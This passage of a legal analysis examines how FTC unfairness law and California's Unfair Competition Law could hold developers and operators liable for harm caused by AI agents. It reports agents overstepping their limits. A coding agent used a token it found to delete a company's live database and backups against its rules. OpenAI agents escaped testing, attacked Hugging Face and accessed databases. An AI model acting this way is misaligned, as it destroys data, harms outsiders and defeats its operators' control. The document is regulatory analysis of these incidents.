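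Qchex had taken some precautions, but they did not protect it from liability. Its monitoring system let staff spot suspicious activity, but they seldom used it. In 2005 the company began to verify bank accounts by depositing between three and twenty cents and asking the user to report the amount. But this covered only newly activated accounts and only one bank account per user, and it did not apply to emailed cheques. An operator whose agent asks for approval before card payments but not before payments from a stored balance would have much the same problem. The trial judge found the case clear enough to decide without a trial. She ordered Neovi to give up $535,358, its entire revenue with no deduction for running costs, and banned it from creating or delivering cheques without proper verification.

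Later in 2010 the same court applied the decision to a payment processor, InterBill, and to Wells, who ran it. Wells had not looked into the business he was processing for and did not react when he received materials that did not match it. The Ninth Circuit (2010) held that carrying out unauthorised transactions was an unfair practice and made the company and Wells jointly liable for everything consumers had lost. An operator that passes an agent's orders to merchants does similar work and may also see warning signs.

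### Rytr and the supply of tools

The FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, targeted the maker of the tool rather than its users. Rytr's subscription included more than 40 writing tools, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. For $29 a month, a user could generate unlimited reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool invented specific details unrelated to what the user typed. It charged that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was itself unfair.

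Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* points out how little harm the FTC alleged. The agency relied on text its investigators had generated and on records showing that some users had produced hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published one. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review tool, and the commissioners approved the case 3–2.

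The charge of supplying the means goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a clothing maker that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The shops that bought them knew the truth but their customers did not, and the Court held the maker responsible for giving the shops the means to commit fraud. Ferguson (2024) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC was stretching this idea to cover anything a liar might use, including pencils, printers and billboards. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, whose maker escaped copyright liability because the machine had substantial lawful uses.

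Ferguson accepted that the seller of a tool with good and bad uses can be liable, but only if the seller "knows, or has reason to know" that the buyer will use the tool to break the law. His example was Waltham Watch, a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, learned that the firm was using the name to mislead customers, and did nothing.

On the unfairness charge, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, joined by Ferguson, argued that the FTC had shown no harm to consumers and had not weighed the tool's benefits, according to Kelley Drye. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), she also warned the agency against using settlements to advance claims that a court would be highly unlikely to accept. This criticism is fair, since no judge ever examined the theory.

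In December 2025, under Chair Ferguson, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the settlement aside. It found in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint failed to allege any likely injury and ignored the benefits of a tool that helps people draft honest reviews. The White House had told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation, so policy played a part as well as law. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the FTC's director of consumer protection, called the original case a grave threat to American AI. The 2025 order shows how the current FTC reads the statute, but it does not bind courts, and a later FTC could read the statute differently.

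### Which side a general-purpose agent falls on

The Qchex and Rytr cases differ most plainly in the evidence. The FTC could show that 155,000 cheques came from Qchex accounts frozen for fraud, but it could not show that any review generated with Rytr had been published. Qchex had also received complaints for years, while the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any misuse.

Qchex also made the cheque and got it to the payee, whereas Rytr gave users a draft that they could correct, discard or post elsewhere. According to the FTC's expert, banks offered nearly everything Qchex did, more cheaply and safely. Rytr's subscription, by contrast, had dozens of ordinary uses.

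A general-purpose agent resembles Qchex in that it places the order or deletes the record itself, and Rytr in its usefulness. The comparison also depends on what the operator knows, which changes over time. A newly released agent with no record of trouble is closer to Rytr, but after thousands of complaints it is closer to Qchex. The operator in the pump case had those complaints on file, so it is closer to Qchex. The operator in the clinic case may not be, if nobody had reported anything similar before.

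Agents can also cause harm without anyone misusing them, which helps the FTC. Fraudsters misused Qchex, and the FTC feared that dishonest businesses would misuse Rytr, but nobody misused anything in the pump case. Ferguson defended the knowledge requirement as a way to protect sellers from "the subsequent acts of independent third parties", and the pump case involves no such party unless the agent counts as one. Ferguson refuses to count it as one, so his argument for requiring knowledge is weak when an agent goes wrong without being misused.

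### Rite Aid and careless use

The FTC has already brought an unfairness case over an automated system that went wrong with no fraudster involved. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran facial recognition cameras in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier theft or other trouble. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the shopper, search them, tell them to leave or call the police. The FTC's complaint of December 2023 alleged thousands of false matches. In one five-day period the system sent over 900 alerts for one person's image, from more than 130 shops as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Staff also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

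The FTC faulted Rite Aid for failing to properly consider the risk of misidentification, test the system's accuracy before using it, keep out poor-quality photographs, train its staff adequately and track how often the alerts were wrong. It did not have to argue that anyone at the company wanted to accuse innocent people, or that the software was an actor. A supplier had disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its contract, which made it harder for Rite Aid to say that it had trusted the product.

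The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. If it later uses another automated system of this kind, it must test the system before launch and regularly afterwards, tell consumers about it, investigate their complaints and shut it down if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition, and because it settled, no court ruled on them.

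The FTC pursued Rite Aid, which used the system, and not the companies that supplied it. The failures the FTC listed are easy to apply to an operator of shopping agents, which could test whether the agent treats a question about price as an order, count how often that happens and act on the result. The causal link may even be shorter for agents, because an employee at Rite Aid decided what to do about each alert, while no one made a decision between the agent's mistake and its payment for the pump.

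### Ferguson's position in 2026

On 25 September 2026, at a Reuters event in Austin, Ferguson objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI agents and promised to keep objecting while he leads the FTC. He argued that when a tool carries out an order, people do not wonder how to deal with the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports his claim that when AI companies had said a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told.

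The FTC chair thinks existing consumer protection and product liability law should be tried before new legislation, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. He had told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator, according to Koenig (2026) in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*.

It is less clear whom he means to hold responsible. PYMNTS presented the remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents. According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Reuters took them to be about the developers who instruct agents. Hennis thinks the logic suggests that whoever gave the instruction is responsible, which is often the company that deployed the agent. Conference remarks do not settle the question by themselves, and a court would still want proof of a practice and of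 causation.

Zweifel-Keegan describes a shift in the administration's message since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack the FTC is reportedly investigating. Brinsa finds Ferguson's position consistent with his Rytr dissent, because in both he looks at direction, knowledge, control and conduct. Brinsa has the stronger legal argument. Ferguson objected in 2024 to punishing a company for what others might do with its product, and a company whose own agent has already acted cannot make that objection.

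### A step nobody asked for

Ferguson's example is a tool that does what someone told it to do. A tool that does something else is a harder case. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. By Brinsa's account, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion also erased the backups. It took about nine seconds, and nobody was asked to approve it.

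PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them, so an audit trail would not show it following instructions, which is what Ferguson said such trails show. But Brinsa points out that the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. The practices to examine are the ones that gave it that access: leaving a token that could delete live data where the agent could read it, and running a cloud platform that carried out the deletion without a second check. The agent's maker might also have to explain why the agent looked for a way around the problem.

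A rule holding a company responsible only if it foresaw its agent's exact act would be nearly impossible to satisfy, since nobody writes an agent's steps beforehand. It would also reward companies for knowing little about their own products. The Neovi decision does not support such a rule. Qchex could predict false cheques, even though it could not have known which cheque would be false or whose account it would empty. Rite Aid likewise had every reason to expect false matches, though it had no reason to expect its system to single out one particular child. When hackers stole customer data from the Wyndham hotel chain, an appeals court also asked whether that kind of harm was foreseeable.

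Foreseeing the type of harm is therefore the better standard, but a lot depends on how the type is described. If "damage by an agent" were specific enough, every harm would be foreseeable. A workable approach is to look at the powers the company gave the agent. A company that lets an agent pay can foresee unwanted payments, and one that lets it delete files can foresee unwanted deletions. It is less obvious that a company that lets an agent browse the web can foresee it exploiting a flaw in a clinic's booking page. That depends on what the company had seen in its own tests and what had happened to others. After the summer of 2026, it would be hard for a large developer to claim that it had never considered this risk.

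The FTC might go further and argue that a company can be liable even for harm that no one could have predicted. Section 45(n) does not mention foresight, and the Neovi court spoke of predictable consequences when discussing companies that contribute to other people's schemes. With an agent, there may be no such people. Few judges are likely to accept this argument, because it would turn almost any costly software bug into an unfair practice, and a company cannot sensibly weigh the cost of preventing a harm that nobody could have expected.

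### The case for leaving general-purpose tools alone

Many people in the industry think the makers of general-purpose tools should not be held responsible for acts they never scripted. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, urged the FTC to withdraw the Rytr settlement and warned that penalising providers of tools with many uses could stifle innovation. The argument is stronger for agents than it was for Rytr, because a developer cannot list everything its agent might do, and the user chooses the task. The ability to find another route when a web form breaks makes an agent both useful and risky. If developers were held responsible for every improvised step, they might stop their agents from improvising, and users would lose much of what they wanted.

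The comparison with the Betamax recorder fits agents poorly. Sony had no control over what people did with the machine at home after it was sold. Most operators run the agent on their own or rented servers, can see what it does and can quickly change its permissions. The comparison also concerns customers who use a product unlawfully, whereas the user who asked for the price of a pump did nothing wrong. If the operator does not bear the cost of the mistake, she does, although she had far less power to prevent it.

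The industry's argument is much stronger when the company has been careful. An agent can do something bizarre even after thorough testing, with tight permissions and a working confirmation step. If the company then repairs the damage quickly, it is hard to identify a practice that caused the injury, and the FTC should probably lose. The unfairness test therefore does not make a company liable for everything its agent does.

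The current FTC may not test any of this soon. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded in February that the agency had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do and was focusing on false claims about them. The reported investigation suggests this may be changing, but it could end without a case.

### Discretion and authority

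In agency law, a principal, the person an agent acts for, authorises what she asks for and whatever the agent reasonably understands her to want done to achieve it. A request for an early appointment does not authorise cancelling someone else's. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the common law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and not as agents in the legal sense, which is close to Ferguson's view.

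Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law mainly to explain why handing over discretion is difficult. A principal cannot spell out every case in advance, so she has to leave some decisions to the agent. With a human agent, she can rely on pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt argues that these methods may work badly for software that acts very quickly, on a large scale and with reasoning that is hard to interpret. For the unfairness test, this suggests that the limits a company sets before the agent starts matter more than supervision afterwards, as at PocketOS, where nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds.

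Agency law would be a poor guide to who should be liable. It often makes employers liable to outsiders for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. If the agent were treated as the user's employee, the patient who lost his appointment could seek compensation from the user, who knew nothing about it and could not control how the agent worked. The FTC can avoid this problem by acting directly against the companies that decided what the agent could do.

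### Developer, operator and user

Brinsa separates the parties by what each controls. The developer sets the agent's instructions, its default behaviour and whether it asks for confirmation. The company that deploys it supplies credentials, access and spending limits. The user makes the immediate request, which may be harmless and still lead to damage because of what the others did. Hennis makes a similar distinction. If an agent crosses a boundary its developer said it would respect, Hennis treats the problem as one of design. If the agent had more access than the job needed, Hennis looks to whoever granted that access.

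In the pump case, most of the responsibility falls on the operator, which chose the default, held the stored card and received the complaints. If a separate developer built the agent, its responsibility depends on what it supplied and what it knew. A developer that provided a confirmation step and warned operators to use it has done most of what the FTC could ask. A developer that knew its model often treated questions as orders, but kept supplying it without warning operators, would be at greater risk of liability, perhaps under the reasoning in Waltham Watch. The user only asked for a price, which hardly caused the purchase. If the FTC sued the developer and the operator together, neither could escape liability by blaming the other, since the Neovi court held that one violation can have several perpetrators.

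Responsibility is harder to divide in the clinic case. The operator let the agent act on websites the operator did not own, and could have prevented it from changing anyone's records but the user's. But the agent caused the harm by exploiting a flaw to finish its task, and that behaviour probably came from how the developer trained the model. The developer is also more likely to have seen similar behaviour in testing. If it had, and released the model without warning operators, the FTC could name that release as the practice. If neither company had any sign of the behaviour, the FTC's case would be weak, however bad the result for the patient. The clinic's faulty booking page also contributed to the harm, but that alone would not be a sufficient defence for the companies, because other people's contributions did not excuse Qchex.

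If the user had told the agent to get him an appointment by any means necessary, Ferguson's remark about tools would apply to him, and the patient might have a claim against him under ordinary tort law. The FTC would have little interest in a private person seeking medical care. His instruction would still matter to the case against the companies, which would argue that he had caused the harm himself. That defense would depend on whether they could have predicted such requests, and it is not hard to predict that some users will be desperate to see a doctor.

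## What counts as substantial injury, and to whom

An FTC unfairness claim can fail even when the agency traces a loss to a specific practice, because the loss was too small or too uncertain, or because it fell on someone the statute does not protect. Section 45(n) requires "substantial injury to consumers" but defines neither "substantial" nor "consumers". The FTC and the courts have interpreted both words in cases about termite contracts, telephone records and home routers, some of which resemble an agent's mistakes much more closely than others.

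### Small sums, risks and distress

Much of the guidance on "substantial" is in the footnotes of the FTC's 1980 policy statement. In one, the FTC counted both small losses to many people and an injury that "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". The statement's examples include goods that sellers coerced people into buying, defective goods bought on credit where the buyer must keep paying the lender, and sample razor blades that a company gave away in a way that let small children get them. The razor blade example is the most useful for agents because the FTC objected to the risk, whether or not any child had been cut, and the families had not bought anything. But the company settled, so no judge ruled on either point.

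Courts have set no minimum dollar amount for substantial injury. Orkin, a pest control company, raised its fixed fees and collected more than $7 million extra from about 200,000 customers, or roughly $35 each. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that this was substantial injury, although no customer had lost much in any one year. Showing that each of an agent's mistaken orders was small therefore does less to help its operator than showing that there were few of them. A flaw that costs each user $35 does trivial harm in an agent with fifty users, but harm comparable to Orkin's fees in one with 200,000, even if both operators were equally careless.

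The FTC does not ordinarily count emotional distress as substantial injury, but its 1980 statement allowed an exception in extreme cases where the agency could clearly show tangible injury. It compared these cases to the harassing late-night calls that Congress has forbidden debt collectors to make. A federal trial court in Wyoming went a little further in 2007, in a case against Accusearch, a website that sold people's confidential telephone records. The court accepted evidence of emotional harm to people whom stalkers and abusive former partners had traced, as well as evidence of the money victims spent changing telephone companies. Distress seems to count more readily when it comes with a financial cost or a danger that a court can identify.

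### Typical losses from agents

Unwanted purchases are the easiest harm to measure, because the injury is the charge and the amount is on the card statement. Other harms that agents cause are harder to value in dollars.

An agent that deletes the wrong folder may destroy something with no obvious monetary value. If a freelance designer loses a client's drawings, the injury is the lost fee or the days she spends redrawing them. If a family loses ten years of photographs, the photographs have almost no market value, and the family's main injury is distress, which the FTC leaves out. The agency could count what a data recovery firm charges, but if no firm can recover the photographs, there is no charge to count, and the loss becomes even harder to bring before a court.

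Judge Coughenour counted the hours that parents spent chasing Amazon for refunds as injury, and the same reasoning covers hours spent undoing what an agent did. It probably doesn't cover the forty minutes a user wastes on an agent that never books anything. Most software wastes some time, and a judge would probably call that trivial unless the FTC could show that the company's conduct had caused a great many people much more harm.

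Leaked data raises the question of whether exposure is an injury before anybody misuses the data. The FTC's case against the hotel chain Wyndham was easy on this point, because the agency alleged that thieves had run up more than $10 million in fraudulent charges on guests' cards. *FTC v. Kochava* was harder. Kochava sold location data from mobile phones, which a buyer could use to work out who had visited an abortion clinic or a church. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's first complaint. He accepted that an invasion of privacy could itself be a substantial injury, but found that the FTC had not shown that this one was serious enough, or that the sales created a significant risk of stalking or similar harm. In 2024 he let a more detailed complaint go ahead.

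An agent would probably meet the Kochava standard if it pasted a user's medical history into a form on the wrong website and the site's staff could read it and knew whose it was, but probably not if it sent her postcode to an extra advertiser. For cases in between, the FTC could draw on established law. Under its 1980 statement, public policies matter more when direct evidence of injury is hard to get, and under the 1994 text they still count as evidence. Every state requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches, which suggests that legislators regard exposure as a harm in itself.

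Worse terms injure a user only in comparison with the terms he could otherwise have had. The man whose travel agent app steered him to a favoured hotel chain paid $120 more over three nights than he needed to, but he got the room he approved. The operator would say that the more expensive hotel was better and that "decent" is a matter of taste. One booking can't show whether the operator is right, so the FTC would do better to take several thousand real requests and run each twice, once with the agent as sold and once with the commission removed from its instructions. If the first set of bookings costs more on average for rooms of similar quality, the difference is a fair measure of what users lost.

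### What "likely to cause" adds

The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before any injury occurs, but how probable the injury must be is unsettled. The "significant risk" in the 1980 footnote sounds easier to prove than "likely", the word Congress chose in 1994. In the case of LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a low probability of very serious harm could be enough. In 2016 a federal appeals court doubted that "likely" could include a low probability.

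*FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017) best shows what can go wrong for the FTC. The FTC alleged that D-Link had left well-known security flaws in its routers and internet-connected home cameras, including login details written permanently into the camera software. It also alleged that a private key D-Link used to vouch for its own programs had been on a public website for about six months. Anyone who found these flaws could have watched people's homes or stolen their files.

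James Donato, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim against D-Link because the agency had not identified anyone whose information had been stolen, whose camera had been accessed without permission, or who had even been inconvenienced. He thought the facts in the complaint made it just as possible that the devices were not likely to cause anyone substantial harm. He allowed the FTC to amend the claim and let some of its deception claims proceed. The FTC pursued only the deception claims, and D-Link settled in 2019 by agreeing to run a software security programme.

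Donato also suggested a way around the problem. A customer who pays for a device that is not reasonably secure has probably suffered something close to a substantial injury at the moment of purchase, especially when the FTC adds up the losses of all the buyers. The same argument applies to paid agents. If people pay $20 a month for an agent that is supposed to ask before spending, and it often fails to ask, each subscriber has received less than they paid for, even if their own agent never went wrong. The theory works best when the company has promised that the agent will ask, and in that case the FTC could also sue for deception.

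D-Link is one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, made before either side had produced evidence, and it binds no other court. Still, it is a fair warning against building a case only on possible harm. A complaint that an agent could empty a bank account, with no example of one doing so, would risk the same ruling.

### Error rates and near misses

The FTC would usually have better evidence of injury in a case about an agent than it had against D-Link. A router flaw causes harm only if an attacker exploits it, and the FTC could not say how often that had happened. An agent will sometimes make mistakes, such as ordering the wrong item, without any attacker, and the operator's logs should record them.

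Suppose an agent handles 10 million shopping requests a month and buys something unasked in one of every 2,000. That is 5,000 unwanted purchases a month. If each leaves the user $30 out of pocket after returns, the total loss is $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year. An operator would say that a 0.05% chance of harm per request is too small to make injury "likely". Whether the operator is right depends on whether a court considers one user or all users together. The 1980 footnote about small harms to many people supports considering them together, as does International Harvester. In that case, a fuel hazard had burned only a small number of people among the users of well over a million tractors, and the FTC still found the failure to warn unfair. Those burns had already happened, though, and they were severe, so an argument that a rare $30 loss is substantial would have to rely on the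 large number of users.

To judge whether an agent causes substantial injury, the FTC needs to know not just its error rate but also how many requests it handles, what a typical mistake costs, and how many mistakes the operator reverses without being asked. The error rate measured in a laboratory may also differ from the rate in people's homes, where requests are vaguer and websites are messier. The agency had a similar problem in the Rytr case, where it relied partly on text that its own investigators had generated.

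Operators face the opposite difficulty when tests find no errors. An agent that makes an unwanted purchase in 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test requests without making one. So an operator that saw no mistakes in 300 tests cannot rule out a 1% error rate, which at 10 million requests a month would mean 100,000 unwanted purchases. A company that tested this lightly and then told the FTC that injury was unlikely would have very little evidence for that claim.

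Near misses are weaker evidence than losses, and how much weaker depends on what stopped the harm. If an agent tries to pay and the operator's own confirmation step catches it, the precaution worked. If the user's bank happened to decline the card, the operator was lucky, and fifty such cases are good evidence that a later attempt will succeed. Near misses also make it hard for a company to claim it could not have foreseen the harm. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that cyber incidents involving agents will come to count as foreseeable risks, and that people will expect companies that use agents to have reasonable protection in place.

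Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which a group of nonprofits filed in California against five AI companies, quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. This forecast is striking evidence of what a company believes, but it would not help the FTC much under 45(n), because the agency has to show that a particular practice is likely to cause a particular kind of injury. A forecast about AI in general identifies no practice that an order could stop, and Donato would probably have called it conclusory. A company's internal estimate of how many times a year one product will misuse payment tools would be far more useful.

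### Who is a consumer

The person an agent acts for is clearly a consumer, even if she pays nothing to use it. The children's games in the Amazon case were free to download, and the razor blades were free samples.

A small business that buys an agent probably counts as a consumer too. *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008) concerned leases for telecoms equipment that a salesman had pushed on small firms and nonprofits, including churches. IFC, which had bought the leases, argued that businesses are not consumers, but a federal trial court in Illinois disagreed. The FTC has since brought several cases on behalf of small firms, including some against lenders that advance cash to shopkeepers.

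That reading is consistent with the statute's history. The simplest explanation for what Congress left out in 1994 is that it meant to exclude harm to a firm as a competitor or trader. A firm that buys software for its own use is in much the same position as an individual consumer. The statute sets no limit on the firm's size, but a judge would be less sympathetic to a bank whose own lawyers drafted the contract.

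In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. PocketOS was using the agent in its own business, so under the reasoning in IFC Credit it could count as a consumer of the agent. It could also count as a consumer of the cloud platform that carried out the deletion. The car rental firms that rely on its software are a step further removed, since they were customers of PocketOS and had not chosen the agent. A traveller who reaches the rental desk and finds no record of her booking is further removed still. She is an ordinary consumer, and if she has to pay more for another car, her loss is the easiest to fit into 45(n), although she may never have heard of PocketOS, Cursor or the model behind it.

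One such deletion might count as a substantial injury, because it can ruin the company and the injuries in International Harvester also fell on few people. But the FTC would have a stronger case if it could show similar deletions at other small firms, or at least a significant risk of them. If somebody recovered the data, the loss would shrink to some days of work.

People who have no dealings with the company can also be consumers. Fraudsters used Qchex, an online cheque service, to take money from bank accounts, and most of the account holders had never signed up to it. Accusearch sold the telephone records of people who had not dealt with it, and the phone owners in Kochava's data had mostly never heard of the company. In each case, though, the harm reached people through something they did buy or use, such as a bank account or a phone.

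The patient in the clinic case fits that pattern. He uses the clinic's services, and he lost six weeks and paid for a private consultation after an agent cancelled his appointment. He might also have become sicker in the meantime, and health risks count as injury. A single patient is a weak basis for a federal case, so the FTC would look for others who had lost appointments in the same way, or for signs that the agent would do it again. The FTC might also hold back because the 1980 statement warns that it may not be appropriate for it to act on health matters that belong mainly to another agency.

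The clinic is in a weaker position. It bought nothing from the operator, and its harm was the staff time spent repairing a calendar, which looks like ordinary damage to a business. The FTC could try to show that the harm reached the clinic's patients through longer waits or higher fees, but the evidence would be weak for one clinic and two days of work.

Some victims of agents aren't consumers in any ordinary sense. The nonprofits' complaint lists incidents involving public institutions, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the police in Philadelphia and a bypass of the paywall around Georgia's vote counts. If an agent's false tip led detectives to question an innocent man, he would have a serious grievance, but it would be hard to say he was harmed as a consumer.

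### The attack on Hugging Face

The real dispute closest to the clinic case is over the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". According to City & State PA (2026), the letter also said the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reported at the end of August that some observers thought consumer protection statutes might not fit internal tests of products that were not on sale.

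The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the risks their technology may pose to consumers. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) states that the inquiry began in the summer and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported agents escaping tests and carrying out cyberattacks. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the inquiry as the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue agents. The FTC can investigate without deciding whether anything unlawful happened, so the inquiry doesn't show how the agency interprets "substantial injury".

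California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing models it knew were dangerous and testing them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He rejects the idea that the machines simply ran out of control and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents were already outside the test environment, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

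The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents shared a message board and that roughly 700 of them carried out attacks, taking some 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

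The figure of 80 is good evidence that OpenAI had a recurring problem, but weak evidence of injury to consumers, because a loss of control need not have hurt anyone outside the company. The details of the incidents might show that outsiders lost something, but Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide them. The figure also gives no rate, because it doesn't include how many tests OpenAI ran.

The eighth paragraph is the most interesting on who suffers the injury. Bonta argues there that people who rely on connected computers, including governments, businesses, civil society organisations and members of the public, should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This group is much wider than "consumers", and the cost he describes falls on people whom no agent has attacked.

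OpenAI objected to being singled out and listed what it had done since July. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened the safeguards in its research systems. Like Amazon's improved password prompts, these steps matter mainly to whether a court should order changes. They do not answer the allegation that the public was at risk in July.

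OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, products or services. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but that nothing else visible to customers was affected. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers.

### What "unfair" means in California

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and each of the three words is a separate ground. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The courts have not agreed on what "unfair" means when the victims are consumers. The state's Supreme Court defined it in 1999 for disputes between competitors and left consumer cases open. The lower courts use three tests in consumer cases, and in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) the Supreme Court noted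 that they were still divided but did not choose a test.

The oldest is a balancing test, in which the court weighs the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the practice. Courts often also ask whether the practice is immoral, oppressive or unscrupulous, wording that dates to the FTC's 1964 cigarette rule. This approach suits Bonta best because a judge could weigh the danger OpenAI's tests created against its reasons for running them without first deciding which victims were consumers.

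Other courts require the public policy to be firmly grounded in a constitutional provision, statute or regulation. For OpenAI's conduct, the possibilities include California's own law against unauthorised access to computers and a California law, in place since 2025, that requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The allegation that OpenAI lacked monitoring would fit the second law well.

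The last test is the federal one in section 45(n). A state appeals court adopted its three parts for consumer cases in *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006). If the judge in San Francisco followed *Camacho*, the unfairness claim would require substantial injury to consumers after all.

Bonta may be able to win without proving that OpenAI's conduct was "unfair". The introduction to his complaint names none of the three tests and relies heavily on OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and robust monitoring. He calls those assurances misleading, which is an argument that OpenAI's practices were fraudulent. He has also claimed public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so the victims don't have to be customers. Breaking into computers could naturally support a claim under the "unlawful" ground, although California's computer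 crime law requires a knowing act and OpenAI will say that it never intended the attack.

The state can sue without proving that anyone lost money. Private plaintiffs must prove a loss of money or property, a requirement California voters added in 2004. That includes the nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before Bonta filed. A 2023 state Supreme Court decision helps them somewhat. It accepted that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, so a group that spends its budget warning the public about rogue agents might qualify. The decision gives some legal basis to Bonta's complaint about the cost of self-protection, at least for organisations that can document the staff time they diverted.

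Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices, return money, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what counts as one violation, which California judges decide case by case. For each defendant, the penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted eighty losses of control, or $44 million if it counted all 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

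### The same facts under the federal test

The FTC would have a harder time than Bonta with the attack on Hugging Face, mostly because of the injury requirement. The FTC could proceed only against the for-profit company, since the FTC Act covers corporations that carry on business for their own or their members' profit. The mismatch that MLex described would probably not stop the FTC. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and a test that ends inside another company's servers affects commerce, whether or not the model was for sale.

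Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and repair its systems, which must have been expensive. These losses are the wrong kind because Hugging Face, like the clinic, was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents arrived. The FTC has a more promising argument about the five datasets. Their owners use Hugging Face's services, as bank customers use a bank, and the FTC could treat them as consumers if they are individuals or small firms. It would then have to show what was in the data. Medical records might satisfy the judge in Kochava, but machine learning examples that the owner meant to publish anyway would do little to support the argument.

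Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The people in those records may be outside the United States, but that alone does not rule out a claim, because since 2006 the FTC Act has covered unfair practices in foreign commerce if they involve important conduct inside the country. Even if the agents did get into the databases, that would not establish that they read anyone's file.

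So the FTC would need to rely on "likely to cause". Against D-Link, it had security flaws but not a single incident. OpenAI has had plenty of incidents, but it is unclear whether they were on course to harm consumers. The best evidence would be an incident in which agents came close to personal data or to a service that people depend on, and stopped for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's precautions. Smalley reports that the state alleges OpenAI deliberately leaves out some safeguards while it trains and tests models. The FTC could easily identify such a practice and, if it continues, could more easily argue that harm from it is likely.

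The cost of self-protection would be the hardest part of California's case to carry over to an FTC case. Money spent guarding against a real danger is a loss, and it would be odd if a company could escape liability because its potential victims had been prudent. But almost everyone with a computer already pays for security because of ordinary criminals, so the FTC would have to show how much OpenAI's tests added to that spending. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), where lawyers and journalists had spent money to avoid government surveillance that they feared but could not prove. It held that people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. The ruling concerned who may sue in federal court, so it doesn't govern the FTC, but a judge could easily find its reasoning persuasive.

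On the facts now public, an unfairness claim based on the Hugging Face attack alone would probably be vulnerable to dismissal. The claim would be much stronger if the other incidents turned out to have affected people's health records, money or access to care. A deception claim based on OpenAI's assurances about its testing would be more direct, but the FTC would have to show that those assurances mattered to consumers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's test environment.

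## When harm is reasonably avoidable if the choice was delegated

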